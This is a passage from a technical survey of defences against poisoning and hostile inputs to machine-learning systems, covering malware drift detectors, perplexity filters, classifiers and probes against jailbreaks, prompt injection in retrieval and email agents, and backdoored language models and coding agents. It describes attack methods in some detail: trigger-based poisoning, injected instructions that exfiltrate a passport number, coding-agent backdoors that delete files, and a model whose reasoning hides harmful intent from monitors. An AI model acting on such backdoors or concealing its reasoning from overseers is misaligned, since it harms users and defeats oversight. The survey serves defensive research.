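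A limit on each source directly restricts the attacker's share, ν, in Kloft and Laskov's formula. If no customer may supply more than 0.1% of the inputs used for updating, an attacker needs 50 accounts to reach 5%. As with query limits, some attackers can easily open that many. The limit also distorts the baseline, because an honest customer who sends 20% of the traffic would count for only 0.1%, and the monitor might flag much of that customer's normal activity.

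Stopping updates when false alarms rise also has a drawback. Innocent drift raises false alarms, so the monitor stops learning just when its baseline most needs updating. The operator then has to decide whether the new inputs are safe to learn from.

### When a drift detector picks the training data

Some malware scanners use a drift detector to select the new programs that differ most from the training data. Analysts inspect and label these programs, and the operator adds them to the training set. This saves work, but it lets an attacker get a program into the training set by making it unusual.

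Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026), in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, tested an attack on a malware classifier paired with a drift detector. The attacker finds a trigger, a set of changes such as unused space at the end of a file, that makes malware look more like harmless software. The attacker adds the trigger to harmless programs and uploads them to a platform that security companies use to share samples. Analysts correctly label these programs as harmless, and the classifier learns to associate the trigger with harmless software. The attacker then adds the trigger to malware. The attack succeeds if the classifier classifies the malware as harmless and the drift detector doesn't rank it among the month's 500 most unusual programs, which analysts inspect.

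The classifier alone was easy to fool. In tests on Windows programs, with just 100 poisoned files in the training set (about 0.3% of it), 87% to 100% of malware carrying the trigger got past the classifier, depending on how the attacker had computed the trigger. The attacker knew only 10% of the original training data.

Adding a drift detector called CADE made the results less predictable. CADE uses a network to compress each program into a short representation, then measures its distance from the centre of each class. The network must also be able to reconstruct the program's original features from the representation. When the operator retrains the network on many poisoned programs, there is little room near the centre of the harmless class to keep their representations distinct. The network therefore moves programs with the trigger further out, where CADE is more likely to flag them. In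 one test, raising the number of poisoned files from 100 to 1,000 roughly doubled the average distance, from 1.15 to 2.33.

More poison can therefore make the attack less successful, which is unusual. But the effect depends on the size of the network. With a larger network, the distance in the same test fell slightly, from 0.63 to 0.59. An attacker can also avoid the effect by using less poison.

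CADE measures how far a program is from the centre of its class, while Transcendent, a rival detector, measures how far it is from the boundary between harmless and malicious software. If an attacker pushes a program far into the harmless side, CADE may flag it for being far from the centre, while Transcendent rates it as a typical harmless program. Running both might catch more attacks, although an attacker who knew about both could aim for a program that passes both.

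### Telling hostile drift from innocent drift

*Online AutoML* (2026) tested whether poisoning sets off a drift detector in models that learn continuously from the network traffic of connected devices. The detector, EDDM, raises an alarm when a model's mistakes start to come closer together. When the attacker flipped labels, no alarm coincided with a poisoned sample. When the attacker added noise to the data at a poisoning rate of 0.4, one of the ordinary model's 24 alarms coincided with a poisoned sample, as did one of the two alarms for a model trained to resist attacks.

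These counts may understate how much poisoning EDDM detected. It raises an alarm when errors accumulate, so poisoning could trigger one later, on a clean sample. Even so, an operator who inspected only the samples that triggered alarms would have found almost none of the poison.

Gradual changes are especially hard to detect. A review of attack detection in power grids, *Cyber-physical attack detection approaches in the wide-area measurement system* (2026), describes one drift test that needs no labels and finds abrupt changes but does poorly on gradual ones. The review recommends ADWIN, which keeps a window of recent data and adjusts its length to the rate of change. This suits drift that no attacker caused, but Kloft and Laskov's formula implies that an attacker with full control needs fewer inputs when the window is shorter, so a monitor that adapts quickly to new conditions can also be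 poisoned more quickly.

StreamToxWatch, an early-stage design from 2023 for systems that learn from streams of data, monitors inputs, drift and model performance together and warns the applications that depend on the model. This combination could have detected both the enormous emails and the sudden rise in misfiled good mail in the SpamBayes attack. The chaff on Abilene would be harder to detect, because it resembles ordinary traffic growth and does no visible damage until the flood begins.

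## Filters for hostile text sent to language models

SpamBayes had to learn only one organisation's mail, and the Abilene monitor only the traffic of 12 nodes. A general language model has no single kind of normal input. Within a minute it may receive a Python file, a question in Tamil, a page of equations and a single misspelt word. A baseline broad enough to accept all of these will also accept most hostile text, which usually consists of ordinary words in an ordinary order.

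Hostile text takes two main forms. In a jailbreak, a user tries to get an answer that the developer trained the model to refuse. In a prompt injection, an outsider hides instructions in something the model reads on a user's behalf, such as an email or a web page.

### Perplexity filters

The simplest text filter uses a language model to measure how predictable a text is. It splits the text into tokens, which are words or word fragments, and computes the perplexity:

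PPL(x) = exp( −(1/t) Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) ).

Here t is the number of tokens, and p is the probability the model assigns to each token given the ones before it. Suppose four tokens have probabilities of 0.2, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. Their product is 0.004, and the perplexity is the fourth root of 1/0.004, or about 4. On average, the model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. If the last two probabilities are 0.001 and 0.0001 instead, the perplexity is 100.

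This looked promising in 2023, when researchers had just published a program that searches for strings that make a model obey a forbidden request. The strings it found were mostly gibberish. In *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, Alon and Kamfonas (2023) generated 1,407 prompts with this program and scored them with GPT-2, a small, older language model. Nearly 90% had a perplexity above 1,000.

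Some normal prompts scored ten times higher than the attacks. These were mostly short texts containing code, mathematics, spelling mistakes or languages other than English. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) reports that GPT-2 assigns "This film is good" a perplexity of 137 but assigns "This film is goodd" 1,045. The best single threshold in Alon and Kamfonas's data was about 1,000, so a filter using it would have flagged the sentence with the typo.

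Alon and Kamfonas solved this by also using the length of the prompt. The attacks were long, because each added a string to a complete request, while the strangest normal prompts were short. A classifier trained on these two numbers caught 355 of 359 machine-made attacks. Its published scores imply about one false alarm in roughly 26,000 normal prompts, which would be low enough even when attacks are very rare. But all the machine-made attacks came from one program with its default settings, so the classifier may have learned only to recognize that program's output. It caught none of the 23 jailbreaks written by people, which were about as predictable as ordinary prose.

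In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) tested a filter whose threshold was the highest perplexity found in a collection of plainly worded harmful requests. The filter lets those requests through, which is reasonable if the model itself can refuse them. It caught at least 99% of the gibberish attacks on each of five models. It also flagged 6.3% of normal instructions on average, ranging from 2.7% to 11.1% depending on the model that computed the perplexity.

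Averaging over a whole prompt can hide a short burst of gibberish. If the first 480 tokens have a perplexity of 20 and the last 20 have a perplexity of 3,000, the whole prompt scores only about 24. Jain and colleagues therefore also scored the text in windows of ten tokens and flagged a prompt if any window exceeded the threshold. The windowed filter flagged 8.9% of normal instructions, or 89,000 a day for a service that receives a million. They considered this rate too high for blocking prompts but suggested using the filter to select prompts for further checks.

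The windowed filter stopped about 80% of attacks even when the attacker knew about it. Jain and colleagues attributed this partly to the search programs available at the time, which were poor at producing text that was both effective and fluent.

By 2025, other attack methods could produce fluent text. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested a perplexity filter on emails with hostile instructions aimed at Google's Gemini models in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the filter caught 75% of the gibberish attacks on one model and 69% on another. It caught none of the attacks from two methods that produce natural language, because an email asking the reader to forward a document is as predictable as any other email.

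### Using a narrower baseline

The choice of scoring model also affects who gets flagged. *Luminol-AIDetect* (2026), a study of how to recognise machine-written text, notes that GPT-2 was trained mostly on English text and that its probability estimates are weaker and less stable in other languages. A service that uses GPT-2 with one threshold for everyone could therefore block many more messages in Tamil than in English.

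One way to reduce such problems is to compare a message with text from the same service. Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026), in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, compare it with the system prompt, the fixed instructions that a company places before every user's message. They measure the entropy of the model's prediction at each token and express it as z, the number of standard deviations above the system prompt's average. A test of this kind keeps a running total, as STAR does. Each token adds z minus a fixed allowance k, and the total never falls below zero.

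With k set to 0.5, a single token at z = 4 raises the total from zero to 3.5, and seven average tokens bring it back to zero. Twenty tokens in a row at z = 1.5 raise the total to 20. The test therefore ignores one odd word but responds to a lasting change. Harmless text can also cause a lasting change, such as a table of measurements that a user pastes below a question.

### Classifiers trained on examples of attacks

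All of these filters except Alon and Kamfonas's classifier compare a text with normal ones and flag what is unusual. They need no examples of attacks, but they can't flag a clearly written request for instructions to make a nerve agent, because its wording is ordinary. A classifier can learn to recognise such a request from labelled examples of harmful and harmless text, but it may miss a new attack that resembles nothing in its training data, even if the text looks strange. Its developers still need normal traffic to set the threshold for flagging text.

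Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes classifiers of this kind. Developers write a "constitution", a list of rules about which content is harmful and which is allowed, and language models generate training examples from it. To cover a new threat, the developers can change the rules and generate new examples. One classifier checks the user's input, and another checks the model's answer as it is generated.

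Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that the 2025 system increased computation by 23% and refused 0.38% of production traffic. They first replaced the input classifier with one that reads the answer together with the question, since an answer can look harmless on its own. This made the system harder to fool but increased its computation by half. They then saved most of that computation by checking every conversation with a classifier that needs little computation and sending only suspicious ones to a better classifier.

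### Probes on the model's own representations

An even cheaper first check is a probe, a small classifier that reads the representations the language model has already computed. A linear probe multiplies each number in the representation by a learned weight, adds the results and converts the sum into a probability:

p = σ(wᵀh + b),

where h is the representation, w the weights, b a constant, and σ a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe reading every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, or some 21,000 times as many.

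The labels for training such a probe cover whole conversations, but the probe has to score each token as it arrives. If a harmful conversation starts with small talk, ordinary training makes the probe more likely to flag small talk. Cunningham and colleagues averaged the probe's scores over 16 tokens and gave more weight in training to tokens with high averages. A token with an average of 3 counts about 148 times as much as one with an average of −2. Training therefore penalises the probe only slightly for scoring the small talk as harmless, but heavily for a confident false alarm in a harmless conversation.

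In the finished system, a linear probe checks every conversation with Claude Sonnet 4.5. If the probe's score is high enough, a second classifier also reads the conversation, and the system combines the two scores. The probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes, so together they are more accurate than either alone. The table compares this system with its predecessors. A "serious jailbreak" is an attack that got the model to answer more than five of eight questions about weapons of mass destruction in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

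| System | Cost relative to the older classifiers | Serious jailbreaks found by testers | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One classifier for question and answer | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier, then a better one | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

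The costs in the table are relative to the cost of the older classifiers, not the cost of running Claude. If those classifiers added about 23% to the cost of running Claude, the newest system would add roughly 0.8%.

The refusal rate of 0.05% was measured on live traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, while the system ran in the background without blocking anything. It flagged about 500 requests per million, some of which may have been harmful, so the false-positive rate was at most about 0.05%. If 100 requests in a million were attacks, at most a fifth of the flags could be correct. The probe alone would have flagged far more, since it sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second classifier.

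Cunningham and colleagues compare the 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% reported in 2025, but most of that improvement didn't come from the probe. In their own comparison, the older design refused only 0.073%, apparently because they had chosen a stricter threshold for raising an alarm. The evidence that the newest system is the hardest to fool is also thin, though its reduction in computation is much clearer. Only one serious jailbreak was found in 198,000 attempts, so the 95% confidence interval extends to about 0.028 per thousand, above the older system's observed rate of 0.019.

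### Long prompts and requests that resemble ordinary work

Hacking requests are harder to separate from normal traffic than requests about chemical weapons, because many programmers have good reasons to ask about security flaws. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) built probes to detect hacking requests in prompts sent to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Google has since used their findings to add probes to Gemini. The table compares their chosen probe with a simple linear probe and with Gemini 2.5 Flash used as a classifier.

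| Error | Chosen probe | Linear probe, averaged over the prompt | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding prompts flagged | 0.7% | 1.1% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions flagged | 6.7% | 11.4% | 14.1% |
| Very long harmless prompts flagged | 1.2% | 0.5% | 0.7% |
| Short attacks missed | 8.6% | 13.7% | 8.6% |
| Attacks in very long prompts missed | 3.0% | 99.1% | 6.1% |
| Attacks over several turns missed | 26.3% | 63.3% | 13.5% |
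| Automated red-teaming attacks missed | 42.5% | 47.6% | 20.7% |

The linear probe missed nearly every attack in a very long prompt because it averages over the whole prompt, and a harmful sentence hardly changes an average over hundreds of thousands of tokens. Perplexity averaged over a whole text can miss a burst of gibberish for the same reason. The chosen probe instead averages over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest result, but a longer prompt then gives it more chances to raise a false alarm. Two other probes that relied on the highest-scoring single tokens flagged 44% and 82% of the long harmless prompts.

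The ordinary coding prompts came partly from real users, but the table does not measure the error rates of the deployed system. At a false alarm rate of 0.7%, a million harmless coding prompts would produce 7,000 alarms. Kramár and colleagues therefore recommend using the probe's decision when its score is clearly high or low and asking a language model about the rest. Sending 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave fewer errors than using the probe or Flash alone, with errors weighted by how much each type matters. A version that cost about a fiftieth as much as Flash alone also did better than Flash, although the error bars were wide.

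Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, built a probe that updates a small summary of the conversation after every token, so its score depends on earlier messages as well as the current one. They also labelled individual requests and actions instead of whole conversations, which helps the probe distinguish a harmful request from the model's harmless refusal.

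The probe runs on Beam, a language model from Reflection AI. In a test on records of agents at work, it detected 93.1% of the harmful passages and flagged 5.44% of the harmless records. The general-purpose model Kimi K3 detected 72.7% when it read the text with a threshold set in the same way. Alfano and colleagues excluded passages that the labelling system could not classify with confidence, and these are probably harder for a monitor too.

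The test records included many harmless tasks that resembled attacks. On a separate collection of 3,217 harmless coding sessions, the probe flagged only 0.56% at the same threshold. A stricter threshold reduced this to 0.09%, but it also lowered the detection rate from 78.7% to 67.6% in a test on single requests about hacking techniques.

With 64 users at once, Beam produced 4.8% fewer tokens per second when the probe shared the model's four graphics processors, and the typical wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Giving the probe a fifth processor cut the loss in tokens per second to 0.6%, the figure in the paper's summary. But the operator then has to pay for 25% more processors, so output per processor falls by about 20%.

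Alfano and colleagues also ran the probe on recorded attacks that had succeeded against Beam. The estimated success rate fell from 8.27% to 0.56% when they counted only attacks that the probe would not have flagged by the end of the answer. The attacker had received no feedback from the probe, so this doesn't show how well the probe would resist someone trying to avoid it. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 defences for language models in *The Attacker Moves Second*. They knew how each defence worked, and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

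### Documents that a model retrieves

A system that uses retrieval-augmented generation converts the user's question into an embedding, finds the stored passages with the most similar embeddings and adds them to the prompt. *RAGPart & RAGMask* (2025) points out that an attack using a planted document succeeds only if the system retrieves the document and its text then changes the answer. For example, an employee might ask which bank account to use for a supplier's invoices. If someone has planted a page about that supplier with a false account number, the system may retrieve the page and the model may repeat the number.

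Email makes this easier, because anyone who knows the address can add a document to the collection. When the user asks for a summary of the latest messages, the model reads the attacker's message along with the others. Language models do not reliably distinguish text they should summarise from instructions they should follow.

Perplexity helps little here. *PoisonedRAG* (2024) found that a filter could catch most planted documents only by flagging a large share of the clean ones. Comparing the documents with each other is also unreliable. *ShieldRAG* (2026) mixed planted documents from several attack methods and found that their similarity to clean documents did not clearly distinguish them. An attacker can also plant enough documents to make up most of what the system retrieves, and the honest document may then look like the outlier.

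*RAGPart & RAGMask* includes a more specific similarity test, which hides selected words in a document and measures how much the document's similarity to the question changes. Suppose hiding a few words lowers the similarity of an honest page about invoices from 0.80 to 0.74, but lowers that of a planted page from 0.82 to 0.35. The planted page's high rank depended on those few words, so the system can move it down the list. However, a short honest page that mentions the supplier only once might also lose much of its similarity.

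A monitor can also check where a document came from and whether it has changed. If only ten employees may edit the company handbook, an edit from any other account is suspicious regardless of its content. The same check is much weaker for an inbox, where messages from strangers are normal. For documents that rarely change, the operator can store a cryptographic hash of each approved version and hold back any version with a different hash until someone reviews it. This would work well for a list of suppliers' bank accounts, but not for a wiki with a thousand edits a day, because someone would have to review every edit.

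Investigators can start tracing a bad answer from the logs that OWASP recommends, which show the passages each request retrieved and who added each document. Operators should also log each document's version and every later edit, because an attacker may change the page back before anyone investigates. In the invoice example, investigators could find the page with the false account number, identify the user account that edited it and list every other request that retrieved the same version. If the model can use tools, they also need a record of its actions, such as any emails it sent after reading the page. These logs contain private questions and documents, so operators have to restrict access to them and decide how long to keep them.

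### Checking the action instead of the document

Shi and colleagues tested two ways to detect prompt injections in retrieved text. In one, a second language model reads both the retrieved text and the main model's response, then judges whether the response follows instructions from the text. This retrieved-data classifier detected 64% to 89% of attacks on Gemini 1.5 Flash and 96% to 98% on Gemini 1.5 Pro.

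The classifier also raised false alarms for 82% of harmless requests on Flash and 31% on Pro. These requests asked for summaries of spam emails, and Shi and colleagues suspect that the classifier confused spam with the offensive or dangerous content it was trained to detect. The rate might be much lower for ordinary work email, but they did not report it separately.

The other method, the user instruction classifier, uses the user's request and the main model's proposed action, but not the retrieved text, to judge whether the action fits the request. For example, writing a passport number into a calendar event clearly doesn't fit a request to summarize the meeting invitation. This is closer to comparing against a baseline than to recognizing known attacks. The user's request determines what is normal, so the method doesn't need a general description of normal text.

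This check was the most effective of the eight defences that Shi and colleagues tested on Gemini 2.0. The attacks were meant to make Gemini copy a passport number into a shared calendar event. With no defence, at least one of three attack methods succeeded in more than 70% of cases. None succeeded in more than 3% with the check in place, even when the researchers optimised the attacks against it.

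The check has less evidence to use when the user's request resembles the attacker's goal. If the user asks the model to read the latest emails and forward some of them, forwarding an email looks plausible, and the recipient's address may be the only sign of an attack. The check may also block useful actions that seem unrelated to the request, such as looking up a colleague's address before answering a question about a meeting. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often this happens, so an operator would have to test the check on normal requests before letting it block anything automatically.

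## Poisoned training data: what can be caught before training and after deployment

Checks on live inputs and actions begin when a request arrives, which may be months after an attacker has poisoned the training data. Before then, the defender can try to stop the attack while collecting the data, during training, and before deploying the model. The 250 poisoned documents from an experiment published in October 2025 are a useful case to follow through these stages.

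### 250 documents among 260 billion tokens

Earlier experiments on poisoning language models usually assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that is 260 million poisoned tokens. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) instead fixes the number of poisoned documents and tests whether poisoning a larger model takes more of them.

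Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger (the word SUDO in angle brackets) and then 400 to 900 tokens of random gibberish. A model that learns from these documents should write gibberish whenever its input contains the trigger and behave normally otherwise.

Souly and colleagues trained models of four sizes from scratch and scattered 100, 250 or 500 of these documents through the training data. They trained every size on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using a fixed computing budget well, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They ran each combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

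| Model size (parameters) | Training data (tokens) | Share made up by 250 poisoned documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

To measure the backdoor's effect, the researchers gave each model 300 text excerpts with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of what it wrote next. A rise of more than 50 meant the text was visibly damaged. With 250 poisoned documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size, even though the largest model was trained on over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. With 100 poisoned documents, the attack failed at every size.

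Two further experiments suggest that the number of poisoned examples matters much more than their share of the training data. In one, a partly trained model with 6.9 billion parameters learned to switch from English to German after a trigger. In the other, a finished chat model learned during fine-tuning to answer harmful requests that contained a trigger. Increasing the clean fine-tuning examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed the attack's success rate.

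Writing gibberish after one fixed phrase is about as simple as a backdoor can be. Anthropic notes that earlier researchers found it harder to plant backdoors that produce insecure code or bypass safety training, so these may need more poisoned documents. The experiment doesn't show what happens above 13 billion parameters, or whether a backdoor from pretraining survives the later training that turns a model into an assistant. In the language-switching test, further training on clean data slowly weakened the backdoor.

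The attacker also has to get the documents into the training data, which Anthropic considers the main obstacle. Someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could make that page longer. But Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens, which would be about 0.27% of Dolma, a public training dataset. That is about 1,700 times the share needed to poison the largest model.

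### Checking the data before training

A provenance check establishes where each document came from, who supplied it and whether it has changed since someone approved it. This can stop an attacker who tampers with a stored dataset. It would not stop 250 pages that an attacker published on the open web, because those pages come from their stated source. If a developer later finds one bad page, they can use the provenance records to remove everything else from the same site.

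A perplexity filter that scores short windows of text would probably catch these particular documents, because each contains hundreds of random tokens in a row. If the average document has 1,000 tokens, the largest model's training data contain 260 million documents. A filter with a 1% false-positive rate would then flag 2.6 million harmless documents along with the 250 poisoned ones.

This would be useless as an alarm, because only about one flag in 10,000 would be correct, but it works well as a filter, because the developer can discard everything flagged without reading it and lose only 1% of the data. After deployment, each false alarm may leave a customer without an answer. Scoring the text with a filter of 124 million parameters also adds only about 0.3% to the compute needed to train the largest model, by the usual estimates of two operations per parameter per token for reading and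 six for training.

However, the discarded 1% would contain a disproportionate share of code, equations and text in less common languages, so the model could become worse at all of them.

Fluent poison is harder to filter because a document that starts in English and continues in German may be an ordinary bilingual page. Souly and colleagues also cite an attack that teaches a model a harmful response to a secret prompt although neither the prompt nor the response appears in the training data, so searching the data for the response would find nothing.

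Anthropic nevertheless calls poisoning "somewhat defense-favored", because the attacker has to choose the documents before the defender inspects the data and the trained model. Someone who alters inputs to a deployed model, by contrast, can study the defence first. The argument is sound for a developer who keeps the training data and continues to examine it as methods improve, but it applies much less to a company that downloads a finished model.

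### Looking for poison in a trained network's representations

Some poisoned examples stand out only after a network has learned from them. The 600 handwritten digits that Gao, Xu and colleagues used to test STRIP each had a small square in the corner and the false label 7. If they came evenly from all ten digits, they made up roughly a tenth of the images labelled 7. The trained network recognises real sevens by their strokes and the poisoned images by the square, so it may represent the two groups differently even though it gives them the same label.

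Activation clustering, which Bryant Chen and colleagues proposed in 2018, looks for these groups:

1. Train the network on all the data, including any poison.
2. Run every image with a given label through it and record the output of the last hidden layer.
3. Compress these representations to a few dimensions and split them into two clusters.
4. Inspect the label if one cluster is much smaller than the other or clearly separate from it.

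A class can also split into clusters when none of its data is poisoned. For example, some people write a seven with a bar through it, and a small cluster of barred sevens could be mistaken for poisoned data.

Spectral signatures, which Brandon Tran, Jerry Li and Aleksander Madry introduced in the same year, give every example a score instead. Let hᵢ be the representation of example i, and μ the average over all n examples with the same label. The developer stacks the differences hᵢ − μ as the rows of a matrix and computes its top right singular vector v, the direction in which the representations vary most. The score is

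sᵢ = ((hᵢ − μ) · v)².

The method removes the 1.5πn examples with the highest scores, where π is the largest share of poison the developer expects, and then retrains the network.

Suppose 1,000 images have the label 7 and 50 of them are poisoned. Along v, the real sevens lie around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and the poisoned images lie near 8, so the average is 0.4. A poisoned image scores (8 − 0.4)², or about 58, while a rather unusual real seven at 2 scores 2.6. A developer who expects at most 5% poison removes the 75 highest-scoring images, which include all 50 poisoned ones and 25 real sevens.

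The method depends on the poison being the main source of variation. If Δ is the difference between the average representations of poisoned and normal examples, the mixture's covariance matrix is

Σ = (1 − π)Σ_normal + πΣ_poison + π(1 − π)ΔΔᵀ.

The last term adds π(1 − π)‖Δ‖² to the variance in the direction of Δ. If neither group varies by more than σ² in any direction, the poison is sure to dominate when

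‖Δ‖ > σ / √(π(1 − π)).

The two averages have to be 4.6σ apart with 5% poison, 10σ apart with 1%, and about 790σ apart with 0.00016%, the share in the largest language model's training data. Spectral signatures therefore suit labelled datasets in which the poison is concentrated under one label. They are unlikely to find 250 documents in a whole pretraining corpus unless the developer first divides the corpus into much smaller groups.

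Both methods also require a second training run to remove what the network has learned. By the estimate above, training, scoring the examples and training again uses about 2.3 times as much computation as training once. The whole process takes minutes for a digit classifier, but few developers of large language models would retrain unless they strongly suspected poisoning. Attackers have also adapted. *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that splits its trigger into pieces so that the poisoned images no longer form a separate group.

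### Clean-label poison

A person who looked at the 600 digits would see threes and fives labelled as sevens. Clean-label poison avoids this weakness. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) counts an attack as clean-label if the poisoned examples must pass a human check that their labels are correct. The emails in the dictionary attack on SpamBayes would also have passed such a check, because they really were spam.

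To plant a clean-label backdoor in the digit classifier, the attacker adds the square only to real sevens. Every label is correct, but the network may still learn to treat the square as evidence for a 7. Because the poisoned images have the strokes of real sevens, their representations stay closer to those of the clean sevens. If the distance Δ shrinks from 8σ to 3σ, the share of poisoned images needed to guarantee a clear spectral signature rises from 1.6% to about 13%.

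The drawback for the attacker is a weaker backdoor, because the network can recognise the poisoned sevens without the square and is less likely to learn to rely on it. After deployment, the trigger still has to override the rest of the picture, so run-time tests such as STRIP and SCALE-UP have a good chance of detecting it.

Another kind of clean-label attack uses no trigger. The attacker chooses one cat picture for the model to misclassify, then slightly alters several dog pictures so that the network represents them much like that cat. The altered pictures keep their correct label, "dog". Training on them can shift the boundary between the classes so that the model classifies the chosen cat as a dog. A person who checks the training data sees ordinary dogs, and an input monitor later receives an unaltered picture of a cat. The developer might still find the poison by running the training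 images through a network trained on other data and looking for dog pictures whose nearest neighbours are mostly cats.

### What adversarial training can repair

Adversarial training changes how the model learns and removes nothing from the data. Ordinary training looks for parameters θ that minimise the average loss L. Adversarial training minimises the loss under the worst change that an attacker could make:

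min_θ E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max_{‖δ‖ ≤ ε} L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ].

For each training image x with label y, the inner maximisation searches within the perturbation budget for the change δ that increases the loss most, usually with projected gradient descent (PGD). The outer minimisation then adjusts the parameters so that the model still labels x + δ as y. With a ten-step search, each training step needs about 11 passes through the network instead of one.

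Adversarial training defends against adversarial examples but does little against most backdoors. Its objective treats every label as correct. If a 3 with the square is labelled 7, the network is trained to classify that image, and everything close to it, as a 7. The square also changes nine pixels by far more than a typical budget of 8/255, so the search can't remove it. Adversarial training may help more against faint clean-label changes, which can be small enough for the search to undo.

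Extra safety training has a similar limitation in language models. According to Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), Anthropic found that a range of safety training methods failed to remove backdoors. This is likely because training on prompts without the trigger reveals little about what the model does when the trigger appears.

### Coding agents with a backdoor in the model file

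A company that downloads a model usually can't inspect its training data. In *Kerkoporta*, Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) at Microsoft and Northeastern University studied this risk for coding agents, which read files and run commands on a user's computer. They assumed that an attacker fine-tunes an open model on poisoned records of coding sessions and publishes the result. When the trigger appears in something the agent reads, the model issues a harmful command, such as one that deletes the user's working files.

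They tested two models, with 4 and 9 billion parameters, and three harmful commands. The fine-tuning data contained about 2,400 clean sessions.

| Poisoned sessions per 100 clean ones | Attack success on tasks like those in training | Attack success in unfamiliar software projects |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or fewer | Above zero in some tests | 0% |
| 25 | 86–100% | 33–63% |
| 50 | 86–100% | 84–95% |

Ten per 100 is about 240 poisoned sessions, close to the 250 documents that were enough to make models produce gibberish. This supports Anthropic's caution about more complex behaviour, although the two studies poisoned different stages of training. Syros and colleagues also used only one size of clean dataset, so their results can't show whether the number or the share of poisoned sessions made the difference.

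Later training on ordinary coding tasks did not remove the backdoor. In the smaller model, attack success in unfamiliar projects went from 94.8% to 96.2%. The model's average score on one coding benchmark rose to 35.6%, above the original clean model's 31.0%, so a customer choosing between the two on that benchmark would have picked the poisoned model.

Tests for strange behaviour would probably have missed it too, because the models almost never issued the harmful command without the trigger. Syros and colleagues also made a version that activated only inside one agent program. In another program, the attack succeeded 0% of the time even with the trigger present, so a customer who tested the model there would not have detected the attack.

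Poison can enter even earlier, during pretraining. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), Hu, Hu and colleagues planted documents in pretraining data and found that the backdoor could survive several kinds of clean training afterwards. This answers one of the questions left open in October 2025, at least for a command-line agent. The main attack used 500,000 synthetic documents, or 0.1% of the training tokens, though they also tested as few as 2,500.

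*Malice in Agentland* describes a third route for poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with the environment where agents work while a developer records their sessions for training. In *Trained to betray*, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn about both poisoned datasets and poisoned model files. The difference matters for defence because a company that downloads a dataset can still filter it before training.

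For companies that download a model, Syros and colleagues recommend checking where it came from, screening its behaviour and testing it in the program that will run it. They also advise running the agent in a sandbox, isolated from the rest of the computer, and giving it only the tools it needs. These two measures don't depend on detecting anything. An agent without network access can't send files to an attacker, and deleting code does little harm if a copy exists elsewhere.

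A monitor could also read the agent's reasoning, since the poisoned models' reasoning explicitly mentioned the trigger. This may not keep working, because other researchers, cited by Syros and colleagues, trained a poisoned model to produce harmful outputs while its written reasoning looked harmless.

### Scanning the finished model

A defender can examine the model itself between training and deployment. This is the first chance to catch some backdoors, because they are made without poisoned data. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes a backdoor made by editing fewer than ten neurons in a finished model. Advanced AI agents found the unusual edits.

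Scanning image classifiers for backdoors can be very fast. Yu and colleagues feed random numbers into the last part of a network, which turns representations into labels. A clean model should spread these inputs fairly evenly over the labels. A backdoor tends to enlarge the region that leads to the attacker's label, so a suspicious number of inputs receive that label. The method needs no images and took 12.69 milliseconds per model. In a test on more than 6,000 backdoored and 700 clean models, it detected 99.03% of the backdoors with a false-positive rate of 2.11%.

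Suppose a website hosts 10,000 classifiers, 100 of which have backdoors. The scan would flag 99 of these and about 209 clean ones, so roughly a third of the alarms would be real. That is workable because the website could examine the roughly 308 flagged models with a slower method. Yu and colleagues report that one older scanner needs more than eight days for a model with 250 classes, which would be too slow to run on every model.

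Language models are harder to scan because a backdoor can make them produce any kind of text. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored language models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The backdoors made the models answer harmful requests, classify dangerous prompts as safe, write negatively, or disparage one famous person. The defender in their tests has the model's weights and knows which behaviour to look for, but lacks the training data and a clean model for comparison.

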